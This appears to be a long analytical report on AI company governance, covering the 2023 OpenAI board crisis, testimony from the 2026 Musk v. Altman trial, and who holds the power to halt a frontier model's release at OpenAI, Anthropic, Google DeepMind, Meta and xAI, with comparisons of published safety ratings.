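On Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. The employees had suggested him in their letter. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024. But he later testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and was replaced by one that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

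### Did employees refuse to recognize the board?

A follower of Weber would say that the directors had formal authority, but the employees would not recognize anyone the directors put in Altman's place. The employees attacked the board's competence but did not deny its legal power to dismiss him, and hundreds posted hearts online in support of his return. Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". He and his colleagues seem to have treated the chief executive's job as one that any qualified person could fill.

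Murati's short time in that office fits this reading. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, whereas Toner thought Murati's own support would do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors could appoint Murati, but they needed her to persuade the staff to accept the appointment, and she would not try.

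The signatures are weaker evidence of personal devotion than they appear, because three of the signers wanted Altman back for other reasons. Murati had given Altman written complaints about his management in 2022. She testified that he created "chaos" and sometimes deceived her, but also that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and feared the company would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

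A fairly small group of devoted followers can produce a nearly unanimous letter. Suppose 30% of employees would follow a leader anywhere, another 40% would leave only if they expected at least a quarter of their colleagues to go, and the last 30% would leave only if they expected most to go. The devoted 30% are enough to bring in the middle group, and the resulting 70% are enough to bring in everyone else. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the letter would have looked the same whether 30% or 90% of the signatories revered Altman.

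### Shares and the offer from Microsoft

Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors at a company valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. The Columbia post suggests that their letter would have meant more if they had not stood to make money from the sale.

The financial motive is plausible, because a collapse would have made the shares nearly worthless. But employees would have caused that collapse themselves by carrying out their threat to leave, so money better explains why they wanted Altman back than why they would have followed him out. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, although his holding was large enough to matter. By May 2026 it was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

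Money and charisma are also hard to separate as reasons for employees' support, because Altman had made many of them rich on paper. An engineer who expected to become a millionaire under Altman had a financial reason to want him back, and could also see that wealth as proof of his gifts.

Microsoft's job offer did more to make the employees' threat to resign credible. Most people who threaten to resign in protest must find new jobs, usually one at a time, but OpenAI's employees could all move together and keep the same leader. When Apple's directors sided against Steve Jobs in 1985, his staff had no such offer, and the decision held. But the offer cannot have started the revolt at OpenAI, because senior researchers quit on Friday and executives were demanding Altman's return over the weekend, before Microsoft made the offer.

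The offer also limited what the board could achieve by standing firm. Toner's remark about letting OpenAI be destroyed makes sense if that would have stopped dangerous work. But if nearly everyone had gone to Microsoft, which already had rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property, they would have continued the work there without a nonprofit board above them. The directors could therefore have moved the work but probably not stopped it, and for Campbell this was a reason to support Altman's return.

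### A decision that almost nobody defended

The directors had 52 pages of accusations, but the employees saw a short announcement with no examples. On Sunday the directors added, again without details, that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their supervision of the company. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification.

The directors may have stayed silent partly because their evidence was not ready to publish. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He also included her claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked him about it. Sutskever did not contact several other people the memo named as witnesses, and said it had not occurred to him. In hindsight he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further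 investigation". He also thought the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

Secrecy made the evidence harder to check. The directors feared that Altman would block the dismissal if he heard about it, so they could not question many of his colleagues beforehand. Surprise let them remove him, but few people inside the company then knew the reasons or had any stake in the decision. Toner complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own concerns had contributed to the dismissal.

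A better explanation might still have failed, since Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman as well as anyone and both signed the letter within three days. Other employees might have reacted differently, because they were loyal to him and had heard little of the case against him. If the directors had given specific examples on Friday, they might have divided the staff before employees began signing.

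The lack of a successor did more obvious damage. The board had called Murati "exceptionally qualified" on Friday, but it had not made sure she would hold the job on its terms. By Monday OpenAI had its third chief executive in four days, Emmett Shear, and the signatories listed the decision to replace Murati among their complaints. Shear, whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy", had neither Altman's backing nor the senior staff's, either of which might have helped employees accept him.

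The directors could have avoided some of these failures by preparing longer. With a willing successor and a documented case, they might have overcome the staff's attachment to Altman. Microsoft's offer would have been much harder to overcome, because a board cannot order employees to stay.

### Was safety the reason?

Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. Many outsiders had assumed that the directors acted to keep a dangerous technology from spreading too quickly. Fortune (2023) repeated a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to turn their research into products.

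A committee of OpenAI's new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that a "breakdown in trust" had led to the dismissal, and it ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances and statements to investors as causes. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but without a full inquiry, advance notice to key people or a chance for Altman to respond. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

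OpenAI released only the summary, and the committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to a board that existed because Altman had won. Still, WilmerHale accepted the old board's public statement as an accurate account of its reasons. Taylor also said the old directors had acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

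Trust and safety were also hard to separate at OpenAI because the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them about risks. McCauley later testified that the nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it worked only if management kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A board that dismisses a chief executive for withholding information is trying to protect its ability to notice a dangerous product, even if it does not object to any particular one at the time.

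### What witnesses said under oath

The testimony came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He asked the court to remove both men and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay about $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

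The most specific claim about safety concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. In a recorded deposition, Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need this review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*; Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in question.

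Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without the safety board's review, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. After the release of GPT-4 earlier that year, she had learned that Microsoft had put out a version without the safety board's approval. She said she was "used to the board not being informed about things", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

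If Murati is right, Altman tried to get around a safety check without firing anyone or changing a rule, simply by saying that the lawyers agreed. This would have worked on a colleague who did not check with the lawyers. Rush, by contrast, had to dismiss people openly to get them out of his way. Outsiders can detect a dismissal much more easily than a false statement in a private conversation.

Murati's account is firsthand. Sutskever described the same episode in his memo, but his description adds no independent support because he heard about it from her and never spoke to Kwon about it. Under questioning, he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. Murati called her concerns about Altman "completely management related", and she now runs a competing company. Sutskever has also founded a competitor, although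 he has a stake in OpenAI and so a strong reason to want it to succeed.

Shivon Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT because nobody had told the directors about it. Zilis works for Elon Musk and has four children with him, so the jury had reason to treat her testimony with caution.

Altman rejected these descriptions. He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. OpenAI said the lawsuit was brought out of resentment by a competitor who had failed to get control of the company.

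*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours before finding that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. The verdict was a complete victory for OpenAI, but it did not settle whether Altman had lied about the safety review or whether the company had betrayed its mission.

### The safety staff who left in 2024

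In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team, so one of its leaders sat on the board until Sutskever lost his seat in the crisis.

Both men left in May 2024. Leike said that management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised, and he joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then closed the team. Its members had been unable to enforce the promise, and commercial products needed the same scarce chips. Closing Superalignment removed researchers who might have found dangers, but the group had never had the power to stop a release.

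Few others who left that year criticized OpenAI in public. Vox reported in May that departing employees had to promise not to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than all their salary. OpenAI dropped the condition after the reports, and Altman said it had never taken back anyone's equity. But employees who believed the threat would have kept quiet anyway, so the small number of complaints before the change is weak evidence of what they thought.

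Later in 2024, OpenAI dissolved a second group, Campbell's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. She could have looked for another post at the company, but she saw none in which she could do the work she wanted, and left. She told the jury that the mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done". She was also concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, but she still thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's.

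The failed dismissal may have weakened the safety staff, but other factors did too. Campbell had watched the company turn from research toward products over several years, and the success of ChatGPT would have encouraged this shift under almost any chief executive. Not everyone left over safety. Sutskever testified that he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better. Fortune (2024) noted that Murati resigned in September 2024 as OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit company. She later founded her own company.

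### A power the board could use only once

An internal check must still work after it has been used, and the board's power to dismiss Altman did not. The directors who left could not try again, and their replacements had seen the dismissal reversed. Altman had also helped set the terms on which the new board began its work.

Dismissal was a poor safety tool even before it failed. It was the directors' strongest power, and they had few options between asking questions and removing the chief executive. By the time they learned that a model's review had been skipped, the model was already in use. It is hard to dismiss a chief executive over one skipped review or one misleading answer, so small grievances accumulated. Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event, and a pattern is much harder to explain to 770 people in one afternoon.

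OpenAI's directors risked the company and their own positions by dismissing Altman, unlike a sailor who stops a landing on an aircraft carrier. If directors had a one-in-four chance of losing their seats each time they tried to overrule a chief executive, they would have about a 24% chance of keeping them through five attempts (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Sensible directors would therefore save the power for an emergency. But the warning signs of a dangerous AI model may be ambiguous, and directors who wait for certainty may act too late.

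The episode led the new board to adopt a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and add more experienced directors. An employee with Murati's concerns could now report them without first having to decide whether the chief executive should go.

The power of dismissal also still exists. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that since OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit has kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But Altman runs both organizations. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself for misconduct. Altman tried to avoid answering but eventually said he had "no present intent" to do it.

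## Who can stop the release of a dangerous AI model today?

At the five best-known American AI companies, executives or the people who report to them decide whether to release a model. OpenAI has the most explicit check, a committee of its nonprofit parent with written authority to halt a release. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, who could order the chief executive to stop a release, although the founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the most dangerous models, but Google's two founders hold most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Meta and xAI each have a founder whom nobody else in the company can overrule for long.

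A company usually publishes its rules for releasing a model in a frontier safety framework, which covers the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The power to overrule a release usually comes from the company's charter and its shares.

| Company | Who decides on release | Who can overrule that | Who appoints the overruler | Founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
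| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, which includes the chief executive | None that elect directors |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | The board of directors | A trust elects four directors, and the founders' share controls the election of three | 50.1%, held jointly by seven people |
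| Google DeepMind | Executives, after internal councils approve the safety plan (2025 policy) | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Shareholders, which in practice means two founders | A little over half, held by two people |
| Meta | Senior managers under the founder (2025 policy) | The founder, and formally the board | The founder | About 61%, held by one person |
| xAI | The founder, as chief executive | Formally, the board of its parent, SpaceX | The founder | A large majority, held by one person |

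### Who signs off on a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, can reject its advice. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman, or someone designated in his place, has the final say on whether the model is safe enough.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the release decision jointly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and required the company to share the decision with the board and the trust. Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer that month. Like Amodei, he is one of Anthropic's seven founders. This makes it easier for him to oppose a release, because Amodei would find it much harder to push out a fellow founder than an ordinary safety manager. But Kaplan also owns a large stake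 in the company, so he has a personal interest in its success.

Google DeepMind has the most bureaucratic procedure. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The February 2025 version required a response plan when a model approached one of these levels. It named three internal councils that might have to approve the plan, including the AGI Safety Council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The councils spread the decision among more people than at OpenAI or Anthropic, but their members are Google employees whose managers can replace them.

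Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta is supposed to stop developing any model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe, and to keep from the public any model that would make one significantly more likely. These rules are strict, but the procedure for applying them is vague. Senior managers decide which description fits a model, and they work for Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive. Meta has agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, but the board has no say over AI models.

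In its August 2025 framework, xAI discussed assigning "risk owners" to particular dangers. It did not set up a committee that could veto a release, so the decision stays with Elon Musk and the people he trusts.

All these people also have to worry about revenue or keeping up with rivals, much as NASA's shuttle managers had to worry about the launch schedule. The companies write their own frameworks and revise them often, so a rule that blocks one model may be gone before the next.

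### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and owns 26% of it. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, could have opposed the change, and OpenAI signed a memorandum with him to settle his conditions.

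The memorandum gives real power to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule or that the model is dangerous, whereas NASA's managers expected the shuttle engineers to prove danger first.

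OpenAI would also find this power harder to withdraw than an internal policy, because it made the commitment to a state official. The attorney general of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, obtained a further condition that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. This condition would make it harder for a lawyer to tell a director, as Helen Toner says one told her in 2023, that letting the company collapse would breach her duties.

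The committee's weakness is its overlap with the company's board. When the reorganization took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, was also a company director. The other committee members could therefore have to halt a product whose development they had supervised. Ellen Aprill, a professor of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". One advantage of the overlap is that people who sit on both boards should hear about products earlier than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, who had complained that they learned about them too late.

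In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, led a research team at OpenAI, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He is a full director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation now has at least two directors, Kolter and Christiano, who can interpret technical test results themselves and have no vote on the commercial board. Other checks were weakened because directors knew only what the chief executive told them and reviewers assessed their own work. This arrangement addresses both problems, but the two directors can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

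That board chooses its own members, and Altman is one of them. He could not lawfully ignore an order from the committee, but a chief executive with enough friends on the board could gradually change who sits on the committee. Altman does not need shares for this, and OpenAI's founders could not use them to elect directors, because the Foundation appoints every director.

### Two special shares at Anthropic

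Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed its initial public offering. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the offering, describes five classes of stock. Two of the classes consist of a single share each, and the holders of these two shares together choose the board.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold its Class F stock through a jointly owned company. This stock carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no equity in Anthropic, holds the Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove the other four directors but gives them no vote on general matters.

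Anthropic's founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the company. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). By those figures, the company has roughly 17 billion shares, and the seven founders together own about 10% of them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which will not reduce the founders' 50.1% of the votes.

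No single founder controls this vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders. While all seven founders remain, Dario Amodei needs the support of three of the other six, who include his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The share also disappears once the number of founders in the joint company has been below three for 90 days. The founders cannot pass the share on to successors, unlike Weber's monarchs, who could pass on a throne.

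KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the founders' share is gone. This will make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as the founders leave.

### How the trust could stop a release

The trustees cannot order anyone to hold back a model, though Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise executives and choose directors who will oppose a release.

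A release decision may also never reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such decisions. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan works in an industry where regulators routinely block products, but neither man is an AI researcher.

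So the trustees might have to learn of the danger, persuade or replace their four directors, and rely on those directors to outvote the other three and order Amodei to stop the release. If he refused, the directors could dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. This process could work for a danger that develops over months, but it would be much too slow for one discovered the week before a launch.

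*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, said that the trust could also block important decisions and that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's governing terms.

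### How independent the trust is

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit, so a founder can't simply dismiss a trustee they dislike. This gives trustees more protection than David Lochridge or Tony Nissen had at OceanGate.

The founders still have some influence over the trust. They helped choose the original trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must give advance notice of new appointments to a committee of Anthropic's board that includes Daniela Amodei, one of the founders. Stock exchange rules normally reserve such committees for independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. That exemption was written for companies with one dominant owner.

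One trustee also went to work for the company he had been overseeing. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been lenient with the company.

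The remaining trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers the industry closely, concludes that the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trust has some relevant expertise, since Stubbs has used AI in his research and has spent his career judging difficult evidence. But its members would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to explain a worrying test result. By contrast, the law requires the director of Naval Reactors to have worked on reactors.

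The trust's majority on the board is also narrower in practice than four to three. In early October, loops found, one of its four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have decided if the two groups had disagreed about a release. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four appointments also needs another party's approval. The trust may therefore be able to choose only three directors freely, one short of a majority.

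### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the founders will largely run the company through their Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust.

Employees have a say through a third special class of stock, Class E. Anthropic issues it to all employees except the founders, and it carries no claim on profits. The S-1 limits it to votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues. These descriptions fit Mowshowitz's reading that the founders' majority cannot change the trust's powers without the employees' consent. Stokel-Walker likewise found that changing the structure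 would take substantial agreement among several parties.

Anthropic's stockholders could override the trustees before the company went public, too. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes "failsafe" provisions in an earlier charter that let large majorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. By September 2026, loops could find no such override in the charter. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the agreement of both the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. He presumed that any way to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

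The S-1 also provides for the trust's share to disappear or pass to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission. According to KSL, the provision's stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but the trustees would no longer choose most directors.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees now hold the override instead of its investors, so outside shareholders can no longer abolish the trust to increase profits. But in a dispute between the trust and the founders, the deciding vote would belong to the founders' staff, the people most likely to be devoted to them. They would have a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees lacked in 2023, when they could only sign a letter threatening to quit.

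A vote could still protect the trust better than a letter does. If Anthropic's employees can vote in secret, those with doubts about the founders can support the trust at little risk. Many people also join Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, and they might side with trustees who wanted to delay a model. But employees also own shares, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money.

### Shareholders without votes

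Anthropic's outside investors have almost no formal say. Anthropic warns buyers of ordinary shares in its S-1 that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner, and their special class of shares carries no vote on general matters.

This protects anyone at Anthropic who wants to postpone a model's release, because disappointed shareholders can't vote that person out. But shareholders also can't force the founders to listen to a warning, which is a loss if the founders' attention protects people, as Zhang's injury data suggest.

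Investors without votes can still apply pressure, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also sell it chips or computing capacity. Zinner notes that these suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, although he has no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence the company. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months after September 2026. A director who wanted to hold back a profitable model for half a year would have to consider how the company would pay what it owes.

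### Meta and xAI

Founders often keep control when they sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Founders usually keep voting control through shares that carry ten votes each. If ordinary shares carry one vote, a founder who holds all of the ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else with just over one eleventh of the total shares, or about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, controlled about 61% of its votes this way in 2025 with roughly 13% of its shares.

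Meta's board could in theory order Zuckerberg to withhold a model, since directors have legal authority over any chief executive. But he can replace the directors at the next shareholder meeting, so the order would last only as long as he tolerated it. Meta has no body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation whose members he could not remove. A safety reviewer at Meta who wants to stop a release therefore depends entirely on Zuckerberg's judgment and on the managers who bring him information.

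At xAI the founder has even more control. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, so whoever controls SpaceX now controls xAI. Before the purchase Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes. xAI started as a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to weigh a public purpose against profit, but it had given up that status by May 2024. NASA could refuse to put astronauts on Musk's spacecraft until it was satisfied with the craft, but it has no such power over his AI models.

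The number of people who must agree may matter more than their share of the votes. Zuckerberg and Musk can each decide alone, while Alphabet needs two founders to agree and Anthropic needs four of seven. If shared decisions are less extreme, as Adams and colleagues argued, Anthropic's 50.1% is safer than Meta's 61%, provided the seven founders sometimes disagree. They left OpenAI together and have worked closely for years, so they may have the same blind spots.

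### Alphabet's committees and its founders

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google in 1998, can together choose every director of its parent company, Alphabet. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who rose through the ranks and founded neither Google nor DeepMind. Page and Brin together held a little over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, through shares with ten votes each. They have this power even though Google has layers of managers and formal launch reviews, and is often seen as the typical bureaucratic AI company.

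Google DeepMind's councils could refuse to approve a model's safety plan, and Pichai could overrule or support them. If Page and Brin both disagreed with Pichai, they could have him replaced. They no longer hold executive posts, and most models probably reach the public without a decision by either of them. Still, the councils depend on the founders' restraint, much as Meta's reviewers depend on Zuckerberg's.

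DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given it more independence. Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who still runs DeepMind, has great prestige among its researchers but no special votes that would give him control. Alphabet's founders have such votes but hold no executive office.

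Founder control and daily procedure vary independently. Alphabet combines controlling founders with elaborate review, while Meta combines a controlling founder with a much looser process. OpenAI's founders hold no controlling votes, yet its framework leaves the release decision to one of them. Sorting these companies into "founder-led" and "bureaucratic" would put Alphabet in both groups and reveal little about who could stop a model. The written procedure usually matters most, because it determines who sees the test results and who has to sign off. Founders' voting control matters when someone refuses to sign off and a founder wants to go ahead.

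## Do founder-controlled AI companies keep weaker safety checks?

Published ratings do not show that founder-run AI companies have weaker safety governance than those run by hired managers. Three companies whose founders controlled the votes scored below six others in late 2025, but three is a very small sample, and the ratings mostly measure written promises. Events in 2025 and 2026 tested some of those promises. At OpenAI, no one stopped a dangerous test in response to a warning, and Anthropic's leaders removed a rule that could have forced them to pause.

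### How SaferAI scores governance and culture

The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, a research group. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, and a firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider").

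Governance makes up a quarter of the total score. It covers who owns each risk, how the company decides whether to release a model, who can challenge managers, who audits the work, what the board oversees and what the public learns. It also covers culture, meaning whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether engineers think about risk in their daily work, and whether staff can report problems without retaliation. One researcher scored these criteria and two others reviewed the results.

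The median company scored 20% for governance. A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve companies would score 75%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the missing practices, such as risk committees and internal auditors, are familiar from banking and nuclear power.

These scores are based only on written frameworks, so a company with careful staff will score badly if its framework is thin, and a company that ignores its framework will still score well if the framework is thorough.

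### Grouping the companies by founder

The table shows who ran each company when SaferAI rated it and whether its founders controlled the votes.

| Company | Founder is chief executive | Founders control the votes | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Not until 2026 | 49% |
| G42 | Unclear | Unclear | 38% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | 35% |
| Microsoft | No | No | 25% |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | 23% |
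| Amazon | No | No | 21% |
| Naver | No | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | No (at Alphabet) | Yes | 12% |
| Magic | Yes | Not public | 10% |
| Cohere | Yes | Not public | 7% |

G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman belongs to the ruling family, fits neither group well, and SaferAI helped write its framework. Without G42, the seven companies with a founder as chief executive average 22%, and the four with a hired chief executive average 19%. But the founder-led companies have the lower median, at 16% compared with 19.5%.

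Small changes in the grouping also reverse or erase the result. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the founders' average to 18%. Google DeepMind is hard to classify too, because Demis Hassabis co-founded it and still runs it but reports to Alphabet's hired chief executive. Counting it as founder-led makes both averages 21%.

Voting control looks more important. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, where founders controlled the votes at the time, average 14%, compared with 28.5% for the other six companies. They also have the three lowest scores. If voting control were unrelated to governance, the chance of those three ranking lowest would be 1 in 84.

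However, Anthropic's founders have since acquired 50.1% of the votes. If Anthropic moved into the founder-controlled group with the same score, the averages would be nearly equal, at 23% and 24%. Its framework predates the founders' majority, so the score is not evidence of how they will use it. The 1-in-84 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the second of two ways of grouping the same companies.

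Microsoft and Amazon, the best examples of large companies run by managers, scored close to the median. Microsoft scored highest on some of the things Weber would have expected of a bureaucracy: naming executives responsible for particular risks, internal audit, and explaining its governance to outsiders. But Anthropic was the only company with a clearly defined executive risk officer, and OpenAI scored highest for its advisory committee, although OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without consulting the committee.

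Founder-led companies ranged from 7% to 49%, and manager-led ones from 12% to 25%. Adams and colleagues' work on powerful executives would predict this, since they found more extreme results under founders. But there were seven founder-led companies and four manager-led ones, and a larger group usually has a wider range. Magic and Cohere are also young companies with far fewer staff than Microsoft.

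### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considers conduct as well as documents. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI and three other companies failed.

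Three of the four governance measures in the index concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns a company's structure and mandate. The grades therefore reflect whether employees can report a danger more than whether anyone can stop the work. The panel did not grade Microsoft or Amazon, and of the five American companies the index covers, only Google has a chief executive who did not help found the company, so the index can't be used to compare founders with managers.

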